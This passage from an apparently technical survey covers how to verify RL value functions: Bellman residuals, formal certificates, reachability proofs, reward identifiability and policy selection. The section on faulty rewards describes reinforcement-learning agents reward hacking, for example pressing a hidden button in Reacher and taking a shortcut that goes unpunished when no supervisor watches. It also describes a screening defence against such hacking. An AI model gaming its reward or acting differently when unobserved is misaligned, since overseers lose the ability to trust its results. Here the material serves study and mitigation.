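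Adding up this inequality along any route from s to the goal shows that h(s) is at most the cost of that route, so a consistent heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. A* can therefore stop searching once it has found a complete route that costs no more than the estimated total cost of any unfinished route.

Straight-line distance on a road map is the usual example. A 5 km road can't bring a driver more than 5 km closer to the destination, so the test holds on every road. If we treat costs as negative rewards, −h is a value function that passes the test V ≥ TV. The leftover term disappears even without discounting because each route ends at the goal, where h is zero.

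A heuristic can fail the test without overestimating. Suppose a step from A to B costs 1 and the step from B to the goal costs 3. Estimates of 4 for A and 1 for B are not too high, since the true costs to the goal are 4 and 3. But the estimate drops by 3 from A to B, a step that costs only 1, so the test fails. Raising the estimate for B to 3 would make the heuristic pass.

### Proving progress towards a goal

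Without discounting, the leftover term may never shrink. The upper-bound test still works for the probability of reaching a goal, because claimed probabilities can't be negative, so dropping the leftover term keeps the inequality true. Chatterjee and colleagues show that a checker can certify an upper bound just by confirming in each state that the claimed probability is at least the recomputed one.

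The lower-bound test can accept a false claim. Suppose the agent waits forever, and the claimed probability of reaching the goal is 0.9. The claim passes in the waiting state because 0.9 ≤ 0.9, but the leftover term stays at 0.9 and the agent never reaches the goal. To rule out such false solutions, the checker needs evidence that the agent makes progress.

Chatterjee and colleagues provide it in the form of a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity as an upper limit on its distance from the goal. Together with the claimed probabilities, it makes up a certificate, meaning data that let a checker prove a bound by testing one state at a time. For a lower bound on the best achievable probability, the checker confirms three things:

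1. In every state, the claimed probability is at most the recomputed one for the best action.
2. The goal has rank 0. Every other state has a rank at least 1 higher than that of some possible next state, and the agent can get there by an action that doesn't lower the expected claimed probability.
3. Every state with a claimed probability above zero has a finite rank.

For the claim of 0.9 in the waiting state, only waiting keeps the expected claim from falling. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the rank would have to be at least 1 higher than itself. Only an infinite rank satisfies that, so the claim fails the third condition. For a claim of 0.5, trying also keeps the expected claim from falling. Trying can reach the goal in one step, so the state can have rank 1 and the certificate is valid.

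The general argument uses a policy that follows the ranks. From any state of finite rank, this policy has some chance of reaching the goal within that many steps. With finitely many states, it can't keep missing that chance forever, so eventually it either reaches the goal or gets stuck among states with a claim of zero. The expected claim starts at the claimed probability, never falls along the way, and ends at the policy's actual probability of reaching the goal, so the claim can't be too high.

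Expected total rewards also need care, because a wrong value can satisfy the Bellman equation. Suppose a state pays 1 per step, and after each step the agent has an even chance of staying or finishing. The true expected total is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation, since ∞ = 1 + ½ × ∞. Chatterjee and colleagues count the total as infinite if the agent has any chance of never finishing, so a certificate for an infinite lower bound must include a ranking function proving that this chance exists.

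### Rounding errors and a verified checker

In exact arithmetic, a program could produce these bounds as it calculates the values. Interval iteration, a common method, starts a lower set of probabilities at 0 and an upper set at 1, then repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to both. Fixed values, such as the goal's, are the exception and keep their known values from the start. Once the program has merged any sets of states where the agent can stay forever, both sequences converge to the true values. Every upper set passes the upper-bound test, and every lower set passes the first condition for a lower bound.

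Rounding can make a local check fail. Suppose a state leads to the goal with probability 2/3 and otherwise to permanent failure. A program that keeps two decimal places stores 0.67, which is above the recomputed value of 2/3, so the check rejects it as a lower bound. Real programs keep about 16 digits, but an exact checker rejects any excess. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason.

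Two remedies for rounding errors were tested. One rounds lower values down and upper values up, so a lower value would be 0.66 instead of 0.67. The other moves each value only part of the way to its recomputed value, which leaves a margin for rounding errors. Both can slow the calculation, and rounding in a fixed direction may prevent the two bounds from getting close enough. The best approximate method combined the two remedies, with a weight of 5% on the old value. An exact method using fractions throughout never produced an invalid certificate.

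The researchers added certificates to Storm, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards from a system's full transition rules. They required the upper and lower bounds to agree to within one part in a million in every state. With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run, the exact method or the best approximate one solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run with the exact method and 1.5 to 4 times as long with the approximate one. The tests also helped the researchers find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

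Those 396 certificates passed a check inside Storm, which could itself contain mistakes. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore built a separate checker with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. They proved that a valid certificate implies the claimed bound and generated the checker's code from the verified definitions. The checker takes a few seconds for systems with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to about a million. Much of that time is spent reading the files. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the files, or the step in which Storm turns a compact description of the system into a list of states and transitions.

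### When a value function is itself a certificate

Some requirements concern behaviour over unlimited time, such as "return to the charging station again and again". To prove that a robot's policy meets this requirement, we can find a function W that is never negative and that falls on average by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 per step whenever the robot is away from the station. Because W can't fall below zero, this decrease can't continue forever, so the robot returns with probability 1. W may rise again at the station. Everywhere else it is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is no higher than its current value.

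Searching for W directly is a constrained optimisation problem that becomes difficult in large systems. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show that an ordinary value function can supply it. Give the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the station and 0 elsewhere. No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so define

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

which is never negative. Away from the station there is no reward, so the Bellman equation reads V^π(s) = γ × expected V^π(s′). The expected next value is therefore V^π(s)/γ, which is higher than V^π(s), and W falls. If the robot needs at most H steps on average to get back, the fall is at least

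ε = (1 − γ)γ^(H − 1)

With γ = 0.99 and H = 50, that is about 0.006.

If W passes the check in every state, the proof is valid wherever W came from, even if it was built from a trained network whose values are inaccurate. The network's accuracy only affects whether W passes. In the example, values within 0.003 of the truth in every state are accurate enough, because they change the expected fall by at most 0.006. This is a demanding standard, since the values can be as high as 100. Less accurate values may also pass, because errors that neighbouring states share cancel when one value is subtracted from the other.

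The theorem covers many more requirements, including combinations of reaching, avoiding and revisiting places. It breaks each requirement into pairs of sets, A and B, such that an agent that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. Abate and colleagues give two ways to set the rewards. The first gives a reward of 1 in B and in any state after which the policy will never visit either set again, so the designer has to know which states those are. The second gives a reward in B, applies a penalty in the part of A outside B, and discounts only those steps. It uses only the requirement, although the reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, and how large depends on how often the policy visits A before it next reaches B.

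Abate and colleagues tested both designs in a maze on a 20 × 20 grid, where the agent moves in its intended direction two-thirds of the time and otherwise slips sideways. They wrote eight requirements, and for each they chose one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. Only the eight policies that satisfy their requirements with probability 1 produced valid certificates. The researchers confirmed the results with PRISM, another program for computing exact probabilities. One policy was rejected even though it succeeded 83% of the time, because this kind of certificate applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1.

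Abate and colleagues computed the values by solving the Bellman equations exactly, so their experiment confirms the theory but does not show that trained networks can pass the checks. They leave networks and continuous states to future work.

### From a residual bound to guaranteed sets

Continuous states can't be tested one by one, so Solanki and colleagues use an automated solver, dReal, to search a region for any point with a residual above a chosen limit. This is possible because the network is a known formula, so its derivatives and residual are formulas too. dReal repeatedly divides the region and rules out parts of it. If it rules out every part, the limit holds at every point, including those a random sample would miss. If the limit is low enough, this check will catch the false valleys described in the previous section.

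The purpose of the method is to find the states from which a system can reach a target. The cost is negative inside the target and zero elsewhere, so the true value is negative exactly where the system can reach it. Suppose the checker has proved that the network's value is within ε of the true one. Then there are two guaranteed sets:

- Every state with a network value below −ε can reach the target. This is the inner set.
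- Every state that can reach the target has a network value of at most ε. This is the outer set.

If the target is a landing site, landing is certainly possible from every state in the inner set. If the target is a hazard, every state outside the outer set is certainly safe.

In discrete time, Solanki and colleagues get ε from the contraction bound given earlier. In continuous time, they divide the largest residual by the discount rate and, for tasks with a time limit, also check the error at the end.

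One test of the method used a double integrator, a standard example with two variables, position and velocity. The controller chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. The target lies within 0.5 of the origin, the discount rate is 1 per second, and the network has two hidden layers of 40 units. The solver dReal proved that the residual is at most 0.1 for all positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. By the theorem, the value error should also be at most 0.1.

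The guaranteed sets are less informative than they might seem. The lowest possible value is −0.5, and a state that needs t seconds to reach the target has a value no lower than −0.5e⁻ᵗ. Even with a perfect network, the inner set would therefore leave out every state that needs more than about 1.6 seconds. The outer set excludes nothing. True values never exceed 0 in this formulation, so a network within 0.1 of them never exceeds the set's cutoff of 0.1.

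There is also a gap at the edge of the region where the solver checked the residual. At position 2 and velocity 2, even the hardest possible braking carries the system 2 units further, well outside that region. Values near the edge therefore depend on states the solver didn't check, much like the logged transition with a missing successor in an earlier section. Solanki and colleagues assume in their discrete-time version that the system can't leave the region. For the version used in their experiment, they mention a bound on the error at the boundary but report only the bound on the residual. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by only about 0.01, which is reassuring but not part of the proof.

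Other value functions can give a useful outer set. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) take a function that is negative inside the target and positive beyond its edge, and score each path by the function's lowest discounted value along it. With a time limit, a state that can't get near the target has a positive value, so a small enough error bound can exclude it. Their Bellman operator is still a contraction.

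The double-integrator experiment has no published running time, but an earlier experiment gives an idea of how long it might take. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) used the same solver and physical system in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, with a network of only 16 hidden units. They calculated which states the system can reach within one unit of time from a small starting region. After each successful proof, they tried to prove a bound 10% tighter. After each counterexample, they retrained the network with extra samples near it.

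| Bound on the value error | Solver time (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1,367 | Proved |
| 0.27 | 22 | Counterexample |
| 0.27, after retraining | 2,735 | Proved |
| 0.243 | 5,537 | Proved |
| 0.2187 | 237 | Counterexample |

More training couldn't bring the sampled residual below the last limit, so the best result was 0.243, after about two and three-quarter hours of solver time. The true value at the centre of the starting region is at most −0.5, so this error is as much as half the depth of the starting region. Proofs took much longer than counterexamples because a proof has to cover every point. The solver allows a small numerical tolerance, so a counterexample may be spurious, but a finding that none exists is exact. Larger networks make the formulas harder to analyse, which limits the method in practice.

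### The price of a proof

All these methods require the exact transition rules. A log or a simulator gives only samples of the next state, and a sample average can't establish an inequality between expected values with certainty. If the rules or the rewards are wrong, the proof is about a different task from the real one.

The checker must also cover every relevant state. The largest systems above with a complete proof have about a million states and come from the tests of Chatterjee and colleagues' verified checker. Storm usually timed out before producing certificates for systems with more than 10 million states. The supermartingale experiment used 400 grid cells, and the solver-based proofs involved two physical variables and at most 80 hidden units.

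A checker can handle larger systems by accepting a statistical guarantee. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a network to predict which states are safe, meaning that a vehicle can reach its goal from them without hitting obstacles. It then tests samples to decide how cautious the prediction needs to be. On 20 random maps, with grids of up to 28 million points, the fraction of certified states that were truly safe was 1.000 to three decimal places, and the method certified about 77% of the safe states. On the finest grid, prediction and certification together took 3.1 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for a conventional solver. This kind of guarantee depends on new maps resembling the sampled ones, and it allows a small chance of error.

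## Can values be consistent with the wrong reward, policy or information?

A Bellman check compares values with a record of rewards, a policy (the rule for choosing actions) and a description of each state. Values can agree perfectly with all three and still mislead if the rewards are faulty, the policy is poor or the values don't account for something important. If the rewards are wrong, any Bellman check, even a proof, is about a different task.

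### Every value function fits some reward

In the opening example, claimed values of 2 for A and 1 for B would have been right if the step from A to B had paid 1.1. The same repair works for any values. Take any Q function and define the reward as

r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected next Q

where "next Q" is the average over the policy's actions, or the maximum when testing for the best policy. If we put this reward into the Bellman equation, the two next-Q terms cancel and leave Q(s, a) = Q(s, a). The residual is zero at every state and action, even if Q is a network with random weights. So if a checker has no record of the rewards and works them out from the values, a pass means nothing.

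An auditor who knows only something about the rewards can still detect some violations. If rewards can't exceed 1, an implied reward of 1.1 is a violation. In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the implied reward for every earlier move has to be zero.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from an expert's behaviour, uses this freedom. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains Q directly on demonstrations that contain no rewards. In its model, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q, and its objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, each reward function has exactly one consistent Q and each Q has exactly one consistent reward. A reward can therefore be computed from the trained Q with a version of the formula above.

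With one demonstration per task, the resulting policies came within 8% of the expert's score on five simulated robot tasks. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This doesn't guarantee accurate values, because correlation ignores constant offsets. If every recovered reward were exactly 0.1 too high, the correlation would be 1, but at γ = 0.99 the values would be 10 too high.

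### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change rewards without changing the best policy, now known as potential-based shaping. Designers use it to give an agent hints during training. In one form, we choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for terminal states, and replace the reward with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(s′)

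If Q(s, a) satisfied the old equation, Q(s, a) + Φ(s) satisfies the new one. This adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so their ranking doesn't change.

For example, suppose the agent in A can quit for 0.5 or go on to B, which is worth 1, and γ = 0.9. The true action values at A are 0.5 for quitting and 0.9 for going on. If Φ(A) = 1.1 and Φ(B) = 0, the new rewards at A are 1.6 for quitting and 1.1 for going on, and the new action values are 1.6 and 2. The wrong values from the opening section, 2 for A and 1 for B, now pass the consistency check at every state, and the agent still prefers going on by 0.4.

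*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) restates a theorem that, for the kind of agent Garg and colleagues assume, two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping. However long we watch such an agent, we cannot narrow the reward down further. Kang also shows that adding any function of the state to Q leaves the main terms of IQ-Learn's training objective unchanged. Only a penalty on large rewards selects one answer from this family, and it isn't guaranteed to select the true one. The Hopper result is therefore good evidence for that task, but it doesn't show that IQ-Learn recovers rewards in general.

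Economists who study sequences of decisions solve the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state. In a model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Suppose an expert in A goes on 60% of the time and quits 40% of the time. If the probabilities are proportional to e^Q, the two action values differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If quitting has a known reward of 0.5, going on must be worth about 0.9. The only action in B has a known reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the reward for going on from A is about 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. An auditor could compare claimed values with values recovered in this way, provided the expert does choose actions according to the assumed rule.

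### Accurate values for a faulty reward

A checker can have a complete record of rewards that doesn't reflect what the designers wanted. In reward hacking, an agent earns more recorded reward by doing worse at the intended task. Its values can still be accurate, because they are meant to predict the recorded reward.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added a hidden button to Reacher, a task in which a robot arm should move to a target. The button gives a reward of 50 when the tip of the arm stays in a small region for 15 steps. With γ = 0.99, this bonus is worth about 43 when it is 15 steps away, so an agent that has learned to press the button should have values about 43 higher at that point. These values will pass a Bellman check against the log, and Monte Carlo estimates will confirm them, because both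 use the same faulty rewards.

To find the error, the checker needs a separate measure of the intended reward. With that reward, the residual is 50 on the step that gives the bonus and zero on the steps before it. Discounting this residual by 15 steps gives 43, the amount by which the learned value exceeds the intended return.

### Screening new experience with trusted values

If an auditor trusts the values more than the incoming rewards, a mismatch can be a warning about the rewards. Opryshko and colleagues use this idea during training. They start with data that contain no reward hacking and use them to train a Q function and a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. Their method then screens new experience as follows:

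1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, accept the transition.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent's networks. Train one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new transition, for the same number of steps.
3. Run both resulting policies in a simulator for n steps. Score each by its predicted rewards plus the discounted Q value at the end, without updating the reward model or Q function used for scoring.
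4. Keep the transition if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

The method needs the second and third steps because a surprising reward may be legitimate. A simpler version that discarded every surprising transition lost useful experience and did not reach the best performance.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the faulty rewards. By the end of training, agents with screening performed the intended task about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

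A version that compared the policy before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the Q function assigns the new behaviour a higher value, and by then the Q function and reward model have both learned from the faulty reward. The same problem would affect an auditor who used an agent's current values to judge the data those values had just been trained on.

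Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the scores of both policies are within ε of their true intended returns, accepting a transition can lower the intended return by at most 2ε, compared with leaving it out. With an exact simulator and enough runs,

ε ≤ (largest reward-model error) × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + (largest Q error) × γⁿ

In most of the grid worlds, γ was 0.95 and n was 30. Errors of 0.01 in the reward model and 1 in Q would give an ε of about 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37. Increasing n makes ε depend less on the error in Q but more on errors in the reward model.

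Much of the benefit appears to come from the trusted data. In another comparison, the researchers trained the reward model on the initial data, froze it and replaced the observed rewards with its predictions, without any screening. These agents matched those trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. They did much worse in Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut goes unpunished if nobody is watching. In one run of a walking task, the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model, so its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

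Screening gave no protection without any initial training. In the simplest grid world, 300 training steps on trusted data were enough for all ten runs to succeed. But the trusted data for the grid worlds had to come from versions without the fault, and a developer who doesn't know about the fault can't build those. For the robot tasks, data from random movements were enough, because these movements rarely triggered the false rewards.

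The protection also weakened when the agents met unfamiliar situations. Increasing the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten made detection less consistent, although the task was otherwise the same. Opryshko and colleagues expect the method to fail on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the track. If the trusted data already include rewards for boosts, the Q function and reward model will both give high scores to collecting them.

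### Accurate values for a poor policy

Even with the right rewards, values that satisfy the fixed-policy equation may describe a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose an agent in state A always quits for 0.5, although continuing is worth 0.9. A claimed value of 0.5 satisfies the fixed-policy equation exactly. In the equation for the best policy, the right-hand side is 0.9, so the same value leaves a residual of −0.4.

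An audit of the agent's own episodes can miss this. Suppose Q is 0.5 for quitting and 0.3 for going on. The agent always takes the action with the higher value, so the log contains only quits, and the Q value for quitting is correct. Even checking the log against the action-value equation for the best policy reveals no violation, because every quit ends the episode. Trying the other action once would reveal a residual of 0.3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6.

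Improving the evaluation doesn't necessarily fix the policy. Many training methods alternate between estimating the current policy's values and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that this process can converge to an arbitrarily bad policy when the values are approximate, even if the best policy is available. This can happen even when the values come from complete observed returns, so the Bellman equation's reliance on estimated next values isn't the only cause.

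### Choices that no single policy can make

The Bellman equation for the best policy takes a separate maximum in every state, which assumes that the agent can combine all those choices in one policy. A system with limited capacity may not be able to combine them. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

Their main example has four states in a row, s₁ to s₄, and no discounting. The agent starts in s₁ and can continue or stop in each state. Continuing leads to the next state, except in s₄, where it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in s₁, where it gives a reward of 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent to s₄ instead of ending the episode. The best plan is to continue all the way, for a return of 2.

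The Q function in the example has only two adjustable weights. One of them, w, determines the value of continuing in s₂ and s₃:

| State | Q for continuing | Q for stopping | The greedy policy continues if |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ | 0.8w | 0 | w is positive |
| s₃ | −w | 0 | w is negative |

No value of w makes the greedy policy continue in both states, so the best plan is unavailable. The best available policy stops in s₁ and continues if it lands in s₄, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

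Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on the equation for the best policy, doesn't find that policy. Continuing in s₂ has a high value only if the agent also continues in s₃, which requires a negative w. But raising the value of continuing in s₂ pushes w up, which favours stopping in s₃. With half of the training actions chosen at random, these conflicting updates lead Q-learning to settle on a compromise policy that stops in both s₁ and s₄ and earns only 0.3. When Lu and colleagues removed the updates that relied on incompatible choices, Q-learning converged to the best available policy.

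For an auditor, the danger is clearest when the values and the policy are separate. A table that gives continuing a value of 2 in every state, along with the correct values for stopping, exactly satisfies the Bellman equation for the best policy. Its values are correct for the task, but too high for a system that can earn at most 0.5. Lu and colleagues note that limits on the policy can cause delusion even if the values are not approximate. Such limits could come from a small policy network or a rule that forbids certain combinations of actions.

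The fixed-policy equation can expose the problem if the checker uses the actions the deployed policy takes. The best available policy stops in s₂, so the true value there is 0 and a claimed value of 2 has a residual of 2.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to store each value with the set of policies that could achieve it. When the algorithm combines values from several states, it keeps only combinations that at least one available policy can carry out. In the example, no available policy continues in both s₂ and s₃, so the algorithm discards the value of 2. They prove that this method finds the best available policy when the algorithm can list every state and action. For larger problems, they offer only approximate methods. A bigger network allows more combinations, but any network of fixed size still rules some out in a large enough task.

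### Calibrated values that miss important differences

Values can also be consistent because they leave out information. Bellman calibration requires only that residuals average to zero among states with the same predicted value. Calibrated values are exactly right for a simplified process in which each such group of states is a single state, but they may be wrong for the real process.

Suppose half of a set of tasks succeed 90% of the time and the other half succeed 10% of the time. A network forecasts a 50% chance of success for every task at each of 1,000 steps, and then the result arrives as 1 or 0. Without discounting, the first 999 TD errors are zero and the last is 0.5 or −0.5, so the mean squared TD error is 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025. Half of all tasks succeed, so the signed errors average zero.

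With a single group, the forecast is therefore perfectly calibrated. It also passes the squared-movement test, because its only change contributes exactly 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Yet every forecast is wrong by 0.4, and nothing in the 1,000 steps distinguishes an easy task from a hard one. A later section describes language-model critics with similarly flat values.

The mean squared TD error gives little help in comparing this forecast with better ones:

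| Forecast | Mean squared TD error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 0.00025 | 0.4 at every step |
| 0.5 at the first step, then 0.9 or 0.1 according to task type | 0.00025 | 0.4 at the first step, then 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 throughout, according to task type | 0.00009 | 0 |

The second forecast is exactly right for 999 of the 1,000 steps but has the same score as the flat one. Its early change adds 0.4² = 0.16, and its smaller error at the end adds 0.09 on average, for a total of 0.25.

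A checker who knows each task's type can detect the flat forecast's error by averaging the TD errors separately for easy and hard tasks. On the last step, the averages are 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for easy tasks and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for hard ones. These are the true residuals, but they occur on only one step in 1,000, so the mean squared residual is 0.00016. If the checker doesn't know which feature matters, comparing each forecast with the final result works better. Halfway through the tasks, the mean squared difference from the result is 0.25 for the flat forecast and 0.09 for each of the other two. This comparison is fair because the noise in final results affects every forecast equally, unlike the noise in one-step targets.

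The two-part bound in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier, applies to discounted tasks:

root mean squared value error ≤ √K/(1 − γ) × (calibration error + lost detail)

Here the calibration error is the root mean square of the groups' average residuals. K measures how far the distribution of states drifts from the data as the simplified process runs, and equals 1 if the policy keeps that distribution unchanged. Lost detail, which the paper calls refinement error, is the error that would remain even after the best relabelling of the predictions.

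The bound doesn't cover the undiscounted example, but the same distinction applies there. If the network had forecast 0.7 for every task, changing all the forecasts to 0.5 would correct the average, and the remaining error of 0.4 would come from lost detail.

The checker can estimate the calibration error without the double-sampling problem by multiplying each transition's TD error by the average TD error of the other transitions in the same group, then averaging the products. The noise averages out, as it does in the kernel method. If the data come from another policy, the checker must also correct the TD errors for the difference between the policies.

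The same groups can be used to repair values by replacing each group's value with its average one-step target and repeating until the values settle. This works well when the predictions are in roughly the right order but on the wrong scale. In one simulation, researchers trained a value function on old rewards, then multiplied each reward by 1.5 and added 2. Recalibrating with a small batch of recent data cut the mean squared value error by about 37%.

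On Hopper, the researchers repaired Q functions for 11 policies, using 20 random splits of the data. The best-performing method reduced the estimated calibration error by 21–23%, depending on the estimator. The mean squared Bellman error stayed almost the same, at 1.002 times its original level, and the error in the policies' predicted returns fell by only about 2%. An auditor who tracked only the calibration error would have missed how little the return predictions improved.

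## Do residuals pick out the better value function in experiments?

A developer who trains a policy on logged data usually ends up with many candidates, made with different algorithms, networks and training times, and has to choose one. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) observes that most research papers avoid this problem by reporting results for the best settings. Finding those settings normally requires running every policy in the environment, which is often infeasible, as Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

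One simple way to choose among learned value functions is to pick the one with the smallest Bellman residual. Experiments with this method seem to contradict each other, partly because they have different goals. In some, the goal is to find the value function with the smallest value error for a fixed policy, while in others it is to find the policy with the highest return. Adding 100 to every value of an accurate value function makes its value error large, but the function can still produce the best policy.

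### Early negative results

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) used mean squared TD error as a baseline for ranking policies from logged data. In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues wrote that both this paper and the one by Paine and colleagues had found TD error a weak guide to policy performance. The explanation at the time was that TD error measures the accuracy of values rather than the quality of a policy, but neither paper analysed the failure in much depth. Paine and colleagues were still optimistic about choosing policies from logs, and could rank them reliably with a careful choice of training algorithm and method for estimating Q.

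*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compares two ways of searching directly among policies, maximising the average value and minimising the average size of V^π − TV^π. This residual measures how much the agent could gain by choosing the best action once and then returning to its policy. It isn't an estimation error, because V^π here is the policy's true value. Maximising the value worked much better. The residual is a meaningful signal only if the sampled states resemble those the best policy visits, which a developer can't easily arrange while still searching for that policy.

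### Training directly on the residual

Fujimoto and colleagues tested value functions for fixed policies on five simulated robots. The simulator and these policies were deterministic, so every TD error was an exact residual, undistorted by noise. For each robot, they recorded logs from increasingly noisy versions of a fully trained policy. At a noise level of 0.5, the robot acted at random half the time and otherwise added a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 to actions that range from −1 to 1.

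The experiments compared two training methods that both use the Bellman equation. The direct method minimises the squared residual, which it can do by changing either the value of the current state-action pair or that of the next pair. Fitted Q-evaluation trains the network on fixed targets from an older copy of the network, then updates the copy and repeats. This approximates repeated application of the Bellman operator.

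| Robot and log | Direct method: mean squared residual | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: mean squared residual | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
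| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

Fitted Q-evaluation had a higher residual than the direct method but a lower value error on every noisy log for all five robots. Value error here is the average absolute error as a fraction of the average true value. On HalfCheetah with noise of 0.5, the direct method's mean squared residual was 1,600 times smaller, so an auditor who went by the residual would have chosen it and got twice the value error. On Humanoid, the same choice would have given six times the value error. Even within the direct method, the residual on HalfCheetah fell from 2.02 to 0.09 as the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, while the value error grew from 0.36 to 0.50.

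The cause is the missing-transition problem described earlier. Because of the added noise, the exact action that the audited policy would take next never appears in the log, so the direct method can give that action whatever value makes the equation balance. Its estimates were usually closer to the value of the noisy policy that produced the log than to that of the audited policy. When Fujimoto and colleagues used it to evaluate a weaker policy, it gave the same answer on the noisiest logs, so its estimate there barely depended on which policy it was evaluating.

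Fitted Q-evaluation can't adjust its targets to suit its current estimates. It relies on the network to estimate reasonable values for unseen actions from similar ones in the log, and in these experiments the network often did. The method's training loss was no better than the residual at identifying which of its networks were accurate.

### When a lower residual did mean a lower error

Residuals were much more useful for comparing networks trained in the same way. Fujimoto and colleagues tested 60 networks per method for each robot on new episodes from the audited policy. For the direct method, the correlation between residual and value error ranged from 0.74 on Hopper to 0.99 on Ant. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.81 on four of the robots, but only 0.11 on Humanoid.

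The same networks gave very different results on a log with noise of 0.1. The correlations for the direct method were now negative on all five robots, from −0.46 to −0.83, so lower residuals tended to go with larger errors. For fitted Q-evaluation, the correlations ranged from −0.90 to 0.85.

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that networks trained by the same method are biased in similar ways. If their errors have a similar pattern of signs, a network with larger errors will also have larger residuals. The pattern differs between methods. The direct method pushes a network towards similar errors in neighbouring states, because those errors cancel in the residual.

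Training a value function to minimize its residual makes a small residual weaker evidence that the values are accurate. A small residual is informative if inaccurate values would be unlikely to produce one. An algorithm that searches for small residuals will also find ways to get them without accurate values, such as shared errors and values for missing actions that make the residual small. Picking the candidate with the lowest residual from a list weakens the evidence in the same way, but much less than a million training steps would. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer trained the values, and trust a small residual less if they were trained directly to minimize it.

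### Better estimates and better candidates

Zitovsky and colleagues replied in 2023 that earlier studies had tested residuals poorly. Some had estimated the residuals badly, some had used logs with too little variety, and some had compared only bad candidate value functions.

A task with four states illustrates the last problem. The candidates were the true Q* and 29 learned Q functions. Among those with large residuals, the one with the smallest residual had a return of only 0.185, although another in the group reached 0.953. When the researchers added the candidates with small residuals, the top-ranked ones all had returns close to the best possible. Residuals therefore identified the good value functions but were little help in choosing among the bad ones.

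The next tests used two tasks with opposite difficulties. In one, an agent balances a bicycle, with little randomness but usually no reward for almost 100 steps. The other simulates a health app, with frequent rewards but a lot of noise and only 30 episodes of 25 steps. Selecting by mean squared TD error worked well for the bicycle and badly for the health app. Importance sampling, which reweights whole observed returns to match another policy, worked well for the health app but badly for the bicycle, because its estimate for almost every bicycle policy was zero. Zitovsky and colleagues' own method, which uses regression to remove the noise from the one-step targets, did well on both.

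Fitted Q-evaluation can also select among policies by estimating each one's return, but its success depended heavily on its own settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bicycle policies it selected scored 0.239 with one choice of settings and 0.878 with another. For the health app, the two scores were 0 and 0.984. In three of these four cases, it selected the candidate trained with the same settings as the evaluator, so a developer who already knew the right settings would have little need for the evaluation.

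The largest test used recorded play from four Atari games, with three datasets per game. For each dataset, the researchers trained two kinds of network and saved 50 versions of each during training, but on Pong they evaluated only one kind. The table gives the average return of the five policies each method ranked highest, on a scale from 0% for the worst possible five to 100% for the best.

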